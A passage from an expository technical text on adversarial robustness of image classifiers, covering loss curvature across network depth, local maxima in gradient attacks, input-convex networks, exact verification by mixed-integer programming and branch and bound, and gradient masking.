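Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this restriction. They claim moderate robustness, in particular against imperceptible perturbations, and note that a large enough γ corresponds to a small enough level of robustness. They also say their analysis gives a reason to prefer smooth activations to ReLU. At a ReLU kink with a positive output weight, the slope jumps upward, so no finite K exists and no γ makes the objective concave. Smooth activations that bend sharply have nearly the same problem. With α = 10 in the example, the bound on K rises to 11, and at γ = 11 the penalised maximum is at δ ≈ −0.02, on the wrong side of the clean input.

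A hard budget sets the same limit for every image, while the penalised problem corresponds to a limit on the average perturbation size over the whole data distribution. The attacker can therefore perturb images more where the loss rises steeply and perturb others less. A guarantee under this average limit doesn't show that any particular image is safe within a given distance.

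## Depth: what stacking layers adds

One hidden layer is enough to trap an attacker at a local maximum. Further layers can make the input curvature much larger and can create many peaks in a small region using few units. Both effects require a non-linear component, such as an activation function.

### Stacked linear layers

Suppose a network multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁, then by W₂, and so on up to W_L, with no activation functions in between. Its logits are Wx, where W is the product W_L⋯W₂W₁. An attacker can multiply the matrices together and then use the exact method for linear models. Depth can change how vulnerable the model is, because the product may have larger or smaller entries than any single matrix, but it doesn't make the worst perturbation harder to find.

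Training, however, becomes non-convex. The earlier toy model with the score v·w·x showed this without an attacker, and the same holds with one. At x = 1, a budget of 0.1 raises the loss for the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from 0.31 to 0.34, which is still below the 0.69 at their midpoint. A one-layer model with the single weight u = vw can produce the same scores, and its worst-case loss is convex in u. Splitting the weight in two only adds a saddle point at (0, 0), where the loss falls if v and w move away from zero with the same sign and rises if their signs differ.

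The same thing happens with the squared loss. Khoury proved that its worst case is convex for a single weight vector, but it is not convex if the weight is a product vw. In this example, the worst-case squared error is 0.01 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but 1 at their midpoint.

### Every layer adds a term to the curvature

With activation functions restored, the activation functions in layer l take inputs zₗ and produce outputs hₗ = σ(zₗ). The next layer then computes zₗ₊₁ = Wₗ₊₁hₗ + bₗ₊₁. The attack objective f is the wrong class's logit minus the true class's.

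If the input moves at constant speed in a direction v, the second derivative of a unit's output is

h″ = σ″(z)(z′)² + σ′(z)z″.

The term σ″(z)(z′)² is new bending from the unit's own activation function. The term σ′(z)z″ is bending that the unit receives from earlier layers, scaled by its slope. In the first layer z″ is zero, because z₁ is linear in the input. Each unit's new bending then passes through the later layers and reaches f multiplied by ∂f/∂h, the sensitivity of f to that unit's output. Adding up the contributions gives the Hessian:

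∇²f = Σₗ Jₗᵀ diag(σ″(zₗ) ⊙ ∂f/∂hₗ) Jₗ.

Here Jₗ is the derivative of zₗ with respect to the input, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) proves this formula for networks of any depth. With one hidden layer, it reduces to the earlier formula because J₁ is W₁ and ∂f/∂h₁ is the vector of output weights.

In a one-layer network those output weights are fixed, but in a deeper network ∂f/∂hₗ depends on the input and can change sign as the input changes. Terms from different layers can also have opposite signs. For example, f(x) = softplus(2 − 2·softplus(x)) has one unit in each of two layers, and its second derivative is 4σ′(u)σ(x)² − 2σ(u)σ′(x), where σ is the sigmoid function and u = 2 − 2·softplus(x).

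| x | Layer 1's term | Layer 2's term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.32 | +0.23 | −0.10 |
| 2 | −0.02 | +0.27 | +0.25 |

So f bends downward at 0 and upward at 2, which a single softplus unit can't do. Mixed curvature makes interior peaks possible but doesn't guarantee them. This function keeps falling as x grows, so it has no interior peaks where an attacker's search could get stuck.

The size of the curvature depends on products of weight matrices. The chain rule gives

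Jₗ = WₗDₗ₋₁Wₗ₋₁⋯D₁W₁,

where each D is a diagonal matrix of activation slopes. Define the norm of a matrix as the most it can stretch a vector. If no slope exceeds 1, the norm of Jₗ is at most the product of the norms of W₁ to Wₗ. This product enters the curvature squared, because Jₗ appears twice, and ∂f/∂hₗ brings in the norms of the remaining layers.

In a softplus network with L hidden layers where every weight matrix (including the output weights) has norm c, layer l's term is therefore at most 0.25·c^(L+l+1). With c = 2, the bound on the total curvature is 2 for one hidden layer, 12 for two and 56 for three. With c = 1, it is 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. With c = ½, it shrinks from 0.031 to 0.023 to 0.014. So whether depth increases the possible curvature depends on the size of the weights.

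This simplifies a bound that Singla and Feizi derive. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) also computes a provable bound, carrying it forward one layer at a time.

### Curvature in trained networks

Singla and Feizi measured the curvature of MNIST networks with 1,024 units in each hidden layer. They grouped the test images by true class and runner-up class, took the largest Hessian eigenvalue found in each group, and averaged these values across the groups. They trained all the networks on perturbed images, and some also with a penalty of 0.01 times the upper bound on curvature.

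| Activation and training | One hidden layer | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, no penalty | 7.2 | 19.2 | 87.0 |
| Tanh, no penalty | 12.8 | 133.8 | 913.7 |
| Sigmoid, with penalty | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Tanh, with penalty | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.9 |

Curvature rises steeply with depth without the penalty but falls with depth when the penalty is applied, and the penalty lowers clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point in every case. The reversal is partly an artefact of the penalty, which constrains deep networks more strongly because the bound is looser for them. For the unpenalised sigmoid networks, the bound is 10 times the measured curvature with one hidden layer and nearly 4,000 times with three. Raw curvature also depends on the scale of the logits, since doubling every logit doubles the curvature without changing any prediction. Some of the growth in the first two rows may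 therefore come from larger logits.

Low curvature made it possible to solve the attack problem exactly. Singla and Feizi's attack uses a distance penalty like that of Sinha and colleagues to make the objective concave, then adjusts the penalty's weight until the perturbation δ* that maximises the penalised objective has length exactly equal to the budget. Any other allowed perturbation is at most as long as δ*, so its penalty is no larger. If it also had a higher f, it would score higher than δ* on the penalised objective, which δ* already maximises. So δ* maximises f over the whole ball.

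With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, this procedure provably found the worst perturbation for only 5% of inputs on the unpenalised sigmoid network with one hidden layer, and for none on the deeper unpenalised networks. After training with a stronger curvature penalty, it succeeded on every input at all three depths. The stronger penalty lowered clean accuracy by about half a point with one hidden layer and by two to three points with three. The worst perturbation can therefore be easier to find exactly on a penalised network with three hidden layers than on an unpenalised network with one.

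Depth also adds computation to each attack step, because the gradient has to pass back through every layer. *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (Seidman, Fazlyab et al., 2020) analyses an algorithm that computes the gradient through the later layers once and reuses it for several small steps. This is possible because the perturbation enters the network only at the first layer, so the attack gradient is the first layer's derivative multiplied by the gradient with respect to that layer's output. The reused gradient stays exact for a logit gap in a stack of linear layers, but in other networks it goes out of date as the perturbation changes. The convergence proof requires smooth activations and a loss that is strongly concave in the perturbation, so it does not cover losses with the local maxima that depth can create.

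### Twenty units and 512 peaks

In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, each unit's kink, where it switches on or off, lies on a flat hyperplane, so a straight line crosses it at most once. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) describes the switching boundaries of units in later layers as bent hyperplanes. Such a boundary can bend wherever it meets the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer, so a straight line may cross it many times.

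The tent map shows how far this can go. On the interval from 0 to 1, let

T(x) = 2·relu(x) − 4·relu(x − ½).

The tent function T rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Applying T to its own output produces two tents. As x goes from 0 to ½, T(x) covers the whole interval from 0 to 1, so T(T(x)) traces a complete tent. As x goes from ½ to 1, T(x) goes back from 1 to 0, and T(T(x)) traces a second one. *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015) describes this step as folding the graph along the horizontal line at ½ and stretching it by a factor of 2. Each further application doubles the number of peaks and needs only two more units.

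| Times applied | ReLU units | Linear pieces | Peaks | Units one hidden layer needs for as many pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | at least 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | at least 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 4 | at least 7 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 512 | at least 1,023 |

The last column follows from the fact that each unit in a single hidden layer adds at most one kink along a line.

Ten applications of the tent map give 512 peaks, but they don't make an attack difficult, because every peak has height 1 and climbing to the nearest one reaches a global maximum. Adding 0.1x to the objective, which takes nine extra units to carry x forward, makes the peaks rise slowly from left to right. The highest is the last, at 1.0999. If only values above 1.0998 count as errors, a search that climbs in sufficiently small steps succeeds from 1/512 of starting points. With a single pixel, the attacker could still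 check every peak, so the example shows that depth multiplies local maxima, but not that the attack is infeasible.

For a fixed number of units, the deepest network doesn't always have the most linear pieces. *On the Number of Regions of Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2022) uses general sawtooth functions, and composing one that has p pieces with one that has q gives p·q pieces. A sawtooth with two pieces takes two units, and one with three pieces takes three. Eighteen units therefore give 2⁹ = 512 pieces when arranged as nine layers of two, but 3⁶ = 729 as six layers of three.

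A shallower network can't even approximate some of these functions well without a huge number of units. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents a theorem by Telgarsky: for every sufficiently large L, there is a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that a ReLU network with at most on the order of L² layers and L² units can compute exactly, but any ReLU network with at most L layers and 2^L units differs from it by at least 1/32 on average. As the book points out, this doesn't prove that training will find the compact deep network.

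The saving also disappears if one measures the size of the weights instead of counting units. Each application of the tent map doubles the slope, which reaches 1,024 after ten. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) defines a norm for the weights a network needs to represent a function. For L applications of the tent map, this norm is at least (2^L − 1)·2^L however deep the network is, which is about a million for L = 10. A limit on this norm would therefore rule out this many tall, closely spaced peaks at any depth.

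### Region counts in ordinary networks

The tent map relies on carefully chosen weights. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) gives lower bounds on the maximum number of linear regions a deep network can have, but acknowledges that randomly drawn weights have a non-zero but possibly very small chance of producing that many. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) tested how fragile such a construction is by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the network's weights and biases. The noise removed most of the linear pieces.

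Hanin and Rolnick proved a bound on the average number of regions in networks with random weights and biases. They count activation regions, which are sets of inputs that switch on the same units. A network has at least as many activation regions as linear regions, so an upper bound on one covers the other. With d inputs and n units, where n is at least d, the average number of activation regions per unit of volume in a large enough cube is at most

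(Tn)^d / d!,

where T is a constant (not the tent map) that depends on how large the units' gradients are and how concentrated the biases are. Depth enters only through T. For sufficiently wide networks at the start of training, T stays bounded.

A unit creates many regions only if it switches on and off many times. Its input must therefore cross the same threshold repeatedly, which requires steep gradients or close coordination between gradients and biases. The tent map has both, with slopes that double at every layer and a threshold exactly halfway up. For one input and 20 units, Hanin and Rolnick estimate that a typical network has around 20 regions, while the tent map has 1,024.

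They also counted regions during training on MNIST, using planes through the origin and two random training images. The count began at about n²/2 (1,800 for three layers of 20 units), dipped slightly and then recovered over 20 epochs, but never grew exponentially. When they trained networks to memorise random labels, a task where more regions would help, the counts also stayed close to their initial values. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, since training could make T large.

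These results show that the tent map is a poor model of an ordinary network, but an exhaustive search is still impractical. The bound n^d/d! doesn't grow exponentially with depth, but it still grows exponentially with the number of pixels. With 10,000 units and the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, it is well over 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

An attacker also cares only about regions near a particular image. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) proposes a measure closer to this, the density of linear regions around the data, averaged over small random changes to the biases. But we can infer little about local maxima even from a local count, because neighbouring regions may have almost the same slope, and a convex network can have a vast number of regions without an isolated peak inside the attacker's box.

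### Input-convex networks

A designer can force a deep network to be convex in its input. Amos and colleagues introduced such input-convex networks, whose hidden layers compute

hₗ = relu(Aₗhₗ₋₁ + Cₗx + bₗ).

Every entry of Aₗ from the second layer onward, and every weight from the last hidden layer to the output, must be zero or positive. Weights that act directly on the input, including all first-layer weights, can have either sign.

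The convexity follows layer by layer. Each first-layer unit is convex in x. Later layers take sums of convex functions with non-negative weights, plus a linear function of x, and these sums are also convex. Applying ReLU keeps them convex because ReLU is convex and never decreases. The curvature formula gives the same result for softplus. The sign constraints make every entry of ∂f/∂hₗ non-negative and σ″ is positive, so no layer can contribute downward curvature.

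Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, use this for problems in which attackers want to change the classification in only one direction. A spammer wants a filter to pass spam and has no reason to make it block ordinary mail. Let g be the network's score, with g > 0 meaning "spam". An attacker who starts from spam has to lower g, which means minimising a convex function over a convex set. A suitable gradient method can therefore get as close as desired to the worst perturbation from any starting point.

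To get ordinary mail classified as spam, an attacker must raise the spam score g. This can be NP-hard, because Soltanalian's max-cut network is itself input-convex. The same network can therefore be easy to attack by lowering g but intractable to attack by raising it.

The easy direction is also the one in which the defender can prove robustness. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so

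g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ ≥ g(x) − ‖∇g(x)‖_q‖δ‖_p.

If g(x) is positive, no perturbation with ‖δ‖_p below g(x)/‖∇g(x)‖_q can change the label. This ratio is the exact distance to the nearest error for a linear model, but it may be smaller than the true distance for a convex model. For example, if g(x) = relu(x) + relu(x − 1) − 0.5 and x = 2, the score is 2.5 and the slope is 2, so the ratio rules out errors only for changes smaller than 1.25. The nearest error is 1.5 away, at x = 0.5.

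The certificate needs only one forward and one backward pass. On CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs, Pfrommer and colleagues computed it in 0.0018 seconds per image. Randomised smoothing, which estimates a classifier's average prediction under random noise, took 5.8 seconds, and α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, took 9.1 seconds for each property it checked. The certificate's ℓ1 distances were similar to or better than the other methods' on all four datasets. Its ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances were comparable but not the best.

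Convexity restricts what the classifier can represent. The inputs with g ≤ 0 form a convex set, so if the classifier assigns two images to that class, it must also assign every blend of them to it. Pfrommer and colleagues show that there is an input-convex network that perfectly separates the cats and dogs in the training set, but the one they trained reached only 73.4% training accuracy. To improve accuracy, they gave the network both x − μ and |x − μ|, where μ is the dataset's mean colour. The certificate still holds after a small correction for how much this mapping can stretch a perturbation. But g is generally no longer convex in the original pixels, so the attack on the protected class may have local minima again.

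### Residual connections, normalisation and attention

Modern networks contain more than weight matrices and activation functions. The chain rule shows how the other common components enter the curvature formula and what effects they could have, but not how large those effects are in trained networks.

A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + F(hₗ₋₁). The added copy is linear, so it has no curvature of its own, but it changes how curvature and slopes pass through the network. Each block now multiplies J by I + F′ instead of F′, where I is the identity matrix. If every F′ has norm at most 0.1, ten blocks without residual connections shrink a change in the input by a factor of at least ten billion, while ten blocks with them can stretch it by a factor of up to 2.6. If the norm is at most 2, the change can grow by a factor of up to 1,024 without residual connections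 and 59,049 with them. For the same weights, residual connections therefore allow more curvature, but the total stays moderate if the blocks have small weights. Residual connections also preserve convexity in an input-convex network, as Pfrommer and colleagues note, because the sum of two convex functions is convex.

Batch normalisation subtracts a mean from each unit's input, divides by a standard deviation s and multiplies by a learned scale. A trained classifier normally uses stored values for the mean and s, so this step is linear during an attack. It adds no term to the formula and only rescales the rows of Wₗ. But if s is 0.1 and the learned scale is 1, the weights grow tenfold, and that layer's squared factor in the curvature grows a hundredfold.

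Layer normalisation computes the mean and standard deviation from the current input's own activations, so it is non-linear and adds curvature even between two linear layers. With two units whose values differ by 2u, it outputs ±u/√(u² + κ), where κ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For κ = 0.00001 this is nearly a step function, with a slope of 316 at u = 0 and about 0.01 at u = 0.1. An attacker could encounter both a sharp bend and a nearly flat region. Wide layers are usually less extreme, because changing one unit hardly changes the standard deviation.

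Attention, which transformers use to combine information from different positions in the input, is also non-linear, even without an activation function. It takes a weighted average of "value" vectors, and a softmax computes the weights from scores. Each score is the dot product of a "query" vector and a "key" vector. The queries, keys and values all depend on the input, so the curvature comes from the softmax, from the product inside each score, and from multiplying the weights by the values.

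Consider two positions holding the numbers x₁ and x₂, with queries, keys and values all equal to the inputs. The output at the first position is

x₂ + p·(x₁ − x₂), where p = sigmoid(x₁(x₁ − x₂)).

When both inputs equal some number X, the second derivative with respect to x₁ is X/2. This grows without limit as X grows, so no curvature bound holds for all inputs, whereas a fully connected softplus network has one. An image classifier with this kind of layer still has bounded curvature because pixels have a limited range, but the bound depends on that range as well as on the weights.

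Measurements on residual networks show mixed curvature. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) examined the boundary between the correct class and a wrong one for 50 CIFAR-10 test images. The curvature of a boundary is the Hessian of the logit gap along the boundary, divided by the length of its gradient, so it doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. At every point they measured, the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others, so neither the correctly classified inputs nor the errors form a convex set near those points. The curvature was larger in directions that an attack had found than in random directions.

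Paiton and colleagues also found that the training method affected boundary curvature more than the architecture did, and that adversarial training made boundaries flatter. Their two main architectures were both residual networks, so comparing them can't show what effect the residual connections have.

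## How often local maxima defeat an attack

A network's loss is generally not concave in the perturbation, so a gradient attack can stop at a local maximum. This defeats the attack only if the classifier is still right at that point and wrong somewhere else within the perturbation budget. An attack can therefore succeed without reaching the global maximum.

On undefended networks, the loss at almost any local maximum is high enough to cause a misclassification. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, trained an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. It classified 90.47% of clean test images correctly, but only 0.07% after 20 steps of PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Local maxima therefore defeated the attack on at most 0.07% of the images.

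Networks trained to resist attacks have fewer adversarial examples within the budget, so a search can more easily miss them. In the comparisons below, attacks missed between 0% and 43% of the vulnerable images, depending on the network and how thoroughly the attack searched.

### 100,000 starts on one image

Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters, using five test images from MNIST and five from CIFAR10. For each image, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the allowed box until the loss stopped rising, on both a conventionally trained network and an adversarially trained one. In every case, the final losses formed a narrow cluster without outliers.

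The runs ended at perturbations about as far apart as two random points in the box would be on average, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. If the loss had been linear, every run would have ended at the same corner.

Along the straight segment joining two of the end points, the loss was convex, highest at the ends and clearly lower in the middle. This dip is better evidence of separate peaks than the large distances between the end points, because points on a broad plateau can also be far apart. The loss along the whole segment was still well above the loss at a random point in the box.

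A loss function can have many widely separated local maxima without hindering an attack. For example, let the loss be |δ₁| + … + |δ₇₈₄| on a box centred at zero. Each of the 2⁷⁸⁴ corners is a local maximum, two randomly chosen corners are at about 90 degrees to each other, and the loss halfway between them is about half its value at the corners. But the loss is the same at every corner, so gradient ascent from almost any starting point reaches a global maximum.

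A real network's loss doesn't have this symmetry, and similar values at 100,000 local maxima don't prove that any of them is the global maximum. If PGD can reach a higher peak only from a region that fills a fraction p of the box, the chance that N random starts all miss that region is (1 − p)^N. With 100,000 starts, the experiment can therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only regions larger than about 0.003% of the box.

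This threshold is less strict than it sounds, because volumes shrink quickly in high dimensions. A region that covers 98% of every pixel's range takes up only 0.98⁷⁸⁴ of an MNIST box, or about 0.00001%. There is a 99% chance that 100,000 random starts would all miss it.

Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no attack using only gradients will find much higher maxima than PGD does. The conjecture covers only what gradient searches can reach, so measuring how far they fall short of the true maximum requires a method that doesn't depend on the starting point.

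### Bounding the true maximum

For a ReLU network, an exact method has to deal with the fact that each unit can be on or off. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, represent this choice by a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If a unit's input z can range from l < 0 to u > 0 within the budget, its output y has to satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

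The first and third constraints force y to be 0 when a = 0, and the second and fourth force y to equal z when a = 1. The rest of the network is linear, so the attack becomes a mixed-integer linear program, a linear optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solvers find the exact maximum given enough time, but the problem is NP-hard, and the time can grow exponentially with the number of units that can switch between the two cases.

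A convex relaxation gives a quick upper bound. It allows a to be any number between 0 and 1, and the constraints then simplify to

max(0, z) ≤ y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These inequalities confine z and y to a triangle that contains the graph of ReLU. The relaxed problem is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. Its maximum can't be lower than the true one, because the relaxation still allows everything the real network can do. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) describes the same idea geometrically. A larger convex set encloses all the outputs an attacker can reach, so if that set contains no errors, the image is robust.

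If the larger set does contain an error, the real network may or may not make one. The solver can then split the problem in two by fixing one unit on in one half and off in the other, and compute a new bound for each half. This method is called branch and bound. It works well on the earlier one-pixel example,

g(δ) = relu(δ) − 2·relu(δ − 0.4) + 4·relu(δ − 0.8), with |δ| ≤ 1.

Suppose that the classifier makes an error when g exceeds 0.5, so the gradient search that got stuck at δ = 0.4 found no error. Branch and bound proceeds as follows:

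1. On the whole interval, the relaxed maximum is 1.26, so an error is possible.
2. With the unit relu(δ − 0.4) off, δ is at most 0.4 and the relaxed maximum is 0.4. This half contains no errors.
3. With that unit on, δ is at least 0.4 and the relaxed maximum is 0.6, at δ = 1. The true value of g there is also 0.6, so this is an adversarial example and the global maximum.

The same approach can handle other activation functions. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) points out that it needs only a way to bound the network's output, and that such bounds exist for sigmoid and tanh.

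Exact search is feasible on some networks because few units can switch within the budget. Tjeng and colleagues studied a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLU units and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. On average, only 121 units could switch. The solver took 3.5 seconds per image, and for more than 95% of images it didn't need to split the problem. On a second network with the same architecture but different training, about 546 units could switch, and the solver averaged 136 seconds per image.

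Relaxation without splitting can be very loose. On small MNIST networks not trained for verification, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best certified ℓ∞ distance was less than half the true distance to the nearest error. The gap was larger for deeper networks.

### How far gradient attacks fall short

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues compared Carlini and Wagner's attack with the true optimum. They used a small MNIST network with 24 units in each layer and 97% accuracy. For ten images and each of the nine wrong labels, they ran the attack, then used the exact solver Reluplex to check whether a closer adversarial example existed. They repeated the check at different distances until they knew the smallest distance to within 0.001.

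With the ℓ∞ norm, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 searches. In those, the average distance was 0.042 for the attack's examples and 0.038 for the closest adversarial examples. On an adversarially trained version of the network, Reluplex finished 81 searches, and the average distances were 0.211 for the attack and 0.193 for the closest examples. The average improvement over the attack was 11.6% for both networks. The gap between the attack's examples and the closest ones could be larger or smaller in the unfinished searches.

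In many cases the gap was much larger than average, with the closest adversarial example 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack had found. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to local minima of the attack's objective. When they moved the original image slightly towards the closest adversarial example and restarted gradient descent, it reached that example. Random moves made little difference. So gradient descent could reach the closest example, but only from starting points that were hard to find by chance.

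An attack that stops at a local minimum may still find an adversarial example, but not the nearest one. If it finds one at distance 0.042 and the nearest is at 0.038, its result is wrong about the image's robustness only for perturbation budgets between those two values.

Tjeng and colleagues measured how often PGD failed to find an adversarial example that existed. They computed exact error rates for several MNIST networks and compared them with the error rates found with PGD. In the table, "certified" training means training to reduce an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The last column shows the share of vulnerable images that PGD missed, counting only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

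| Network and training | ε | Clean error | Error under PGD | True worst-case error | Vulnerable images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, adversarial | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| Convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Convolutional, certified | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Convolutional, certified | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
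| Convolutional, certified | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

PGD missed more with larger budgets, but each row is a separately trained network, so the budget is not the only difference. In a further test on the four convolutional networks, Tjeng and colleagues ran PGD from a single random start and grouped the vulnerable images by distance to their nearest adversarial example. PGD nearly always succeeded when that distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached the budget, which helps explain the misses.

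This pattern fits the idea of a small target region. If the nearest error is close to the clean image, errors probably fill much of the box, so many starting points lead to one. If the nearest error is almost at the edge of the budget, errors may fill only a tiny part of the box. Tjeng and colleagues warn that a network could therefore look robust when it isn't, if training pushes its errors to just inside the budget.

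### Searching for what PGD misses

Some of these misses happen because the attack searches too little. A stronger attack can use more steps and random starts, and target each wrong class separately. But if it still searches only by changing pixels, it may keep returning to the same local maxima.

An attack can search the on-off patterns of the ReLU units instead. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, proposed an early version that optimises directly over the network's linear regions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, combined this kind of search with gradient attacks and branch and bound:

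1. Gradient attacks supply a pool of near-misses, which are perturbed images that the network still classifies correctly by a small margin.
2. The search fixes several units at a time on or off and bounds the margin for each combination. It discards combinations that can't contain an error and concentrates on those with the most negative bounds.
3. A mixed-integer solver examines the most promising combinations. To save time, it also fixes units that are in the same state in nearly all the near-misses.
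4. In parallel, the solver starts from individual near-misses. It keeps most units as they are and changes only those on which the near-misses disagree.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on images that had already survived extensive attacks. For each of eight networks, they first attacked all 10,000 test images with two versions of PGD, using 1,000 steps and 500 random starts, and with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks described below. They then used the verifier α,β-CROWN to try to prove the remaining images robust.

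Two of the networks came from the study by Tjeng and colleagues. Their budgets and clean accuracies suggest that they are its two CIFAR-10 networks, both of which had certified training. In that study, PGD found errors on 48.23% of test images for the smaller network. The stronger attacks raised this to 49.85%, and the verifier proved that every other image was robust, so these attacks had missed no errors. On the larger network, only one image remained undecided.

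The other six networks had adversarial training and were much harder to verify. In total, the initial attacks on these six networks found adversarial examples for 13,430 correctly classified images and left 3,200 undecided. With a one-hour limit per image, the new method then found adversarial examples for 88 of the 3,200, and a general-purpose mixed-integer solver found them for 56. The initial attacks had therefore missed between 0.7% and 19% of the vulnerable images. The range is wide because 3,112 images are still undecided.

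The near-misses were the most useful part of the method. On one MNIST network, the search found only 6 to 10 adversarial examples without step 4, while the full method found 32. So most of the missed examples had on-off patterns similar to those of a near-miss. Running PGD again from the near-misses didn't help because earlier attacks had already optimised them as far as they could, as happens at a true local maximum.

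The method often takes minutes per image, compared with seconds for a gradient attack. Zhang and colleagues intend it for networks small enough for verifiers to handle. For large vision models, nobody can yet measure directly how many adversarial examples the best attacks miss.

### Why one step is enough on random networks

Theory offers a partial explanation for why gradient attacks succeed so often. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer and random weights,

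f(x) = (1/√k)·[a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + aₖψ(wₖ·x)],

where ψ is the activation function and the sign of f is the prediction. Each output weight aⱼ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the entries of each wⱼ are Gaussian with variance 1/d, where d is the number of pixels. The input x has length √d. For a smooth activation, three things are then true with high probability, ignoring constants and logarithms:

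- The score f(x) is no larger than about 1.
- The gradient of f has length about 1.
- The curvature of f in any direction is at most about 1/√d.

A step of length 1 along the gradient therefore changes f by about 1, enough to reverse its sign. Curvature changes the result by only about 1/(2√d), or 0.02 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. The step is also short compared with the input, which has length 28 for MNIST.

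The curvature is small because the output weights have random signs, so with many units, the upward and downward terms in the one-layer curvature formula mostly cancel.

These results depend on the width, depth and activation function of the network:

- For smooth activations, Bubeck and colleagues need ψ and its derivative to have bounded slopes. The number of hidden units k must be large enough for averages to be reliable, but less than exponential in d.
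- For ReLU, their proof needs k to be at least about d·log²d, and again less than exponential in d. Daniely and Schacham had already proved that gradient descent with several steps finds adversarial examples when k is much smaller than d. This leaves a gap for widths close to d.
- *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result for one hidden layer to a wider class of activations. As the width and the number of pixels grow, a suitable gradient step reverses the prediction while its size relative to the input shrinks to zero.
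- Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, cover ReLU networks of any fixed depth. The narrowest layer has to be wider than a certain power of the logarithm of the widest, and this power grows with depth.

The guarantee of Bartlett and colleagues also allows a larger perturbation for deeper networks. It needs some limit on depth, because they show that a random ReLU network can compute an almost constant function if its depth grows like a suitable power of the number of pixels. A small perturbation then can't change the prediction.

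The theorems support the early suggestion by Goodfellow and colleagues that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. But the theorems apply to networks with random weights, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks remain close to linear. The theorems also cover only perturbations that are short compared with the input. Mądry and colleagues let each MNIST pixel change by up to 0.3, which allows an ℓ2 length of up to 8.4, nearly the length of a typical MNIST image. The many separate maxima they found therefore do not contradict the theorems.

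### Zero gradients, misleading gradients and true maxima

A gradient attack can also fail without getting stuck at a local maximum. The gradient may be zero on a plateau, or it may point in a direction that doesn't raise the loss. Researchers call this gradient masking or obfuscated gradients. It can make a defence look strong even though adversarial examples are easy to find by other means.

| Problem | What happens near the current point | What can help |
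|---|---|---|
| Zero gradient on a plateau | Small changes leave the computed loss the same | A loss that doesn't flatten, such as the margin |
| Noisy or misleading gradient | Some small steps raise the loss, but the gradient doesn't show which | Averaging over any randomness, or using loss values alone |
| True local maximum | No small allowed step raises the loss | New starting points, other target classes or an exact search |

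Defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner broke in 2016, is an example of the first problem. The defence divides the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax during training, but not when the network is in use. If the temperature is 100 and the network learns a margin of 5 after the division, the margin without it is 500.

At a logit margin of 500, a wrong class has a probability of about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the probability to zero. The cross-entropy gradient then becomes exactly zero, so neither FGSM nor PGD changes the image. Dividing the logits by 100 restores the gradient without changing any predictions.

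In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and concluded that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which hinder gradient-based attacks. Their own attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. When computing the gradient, they replaced operations that had no useful gradient with smooth approximations, and they averaged over many random draws if the defence was random. These defences therefore seemed robust largely because they had been tested with unsuitable attacks, not because of local maxima that a well-designed attack would still face.

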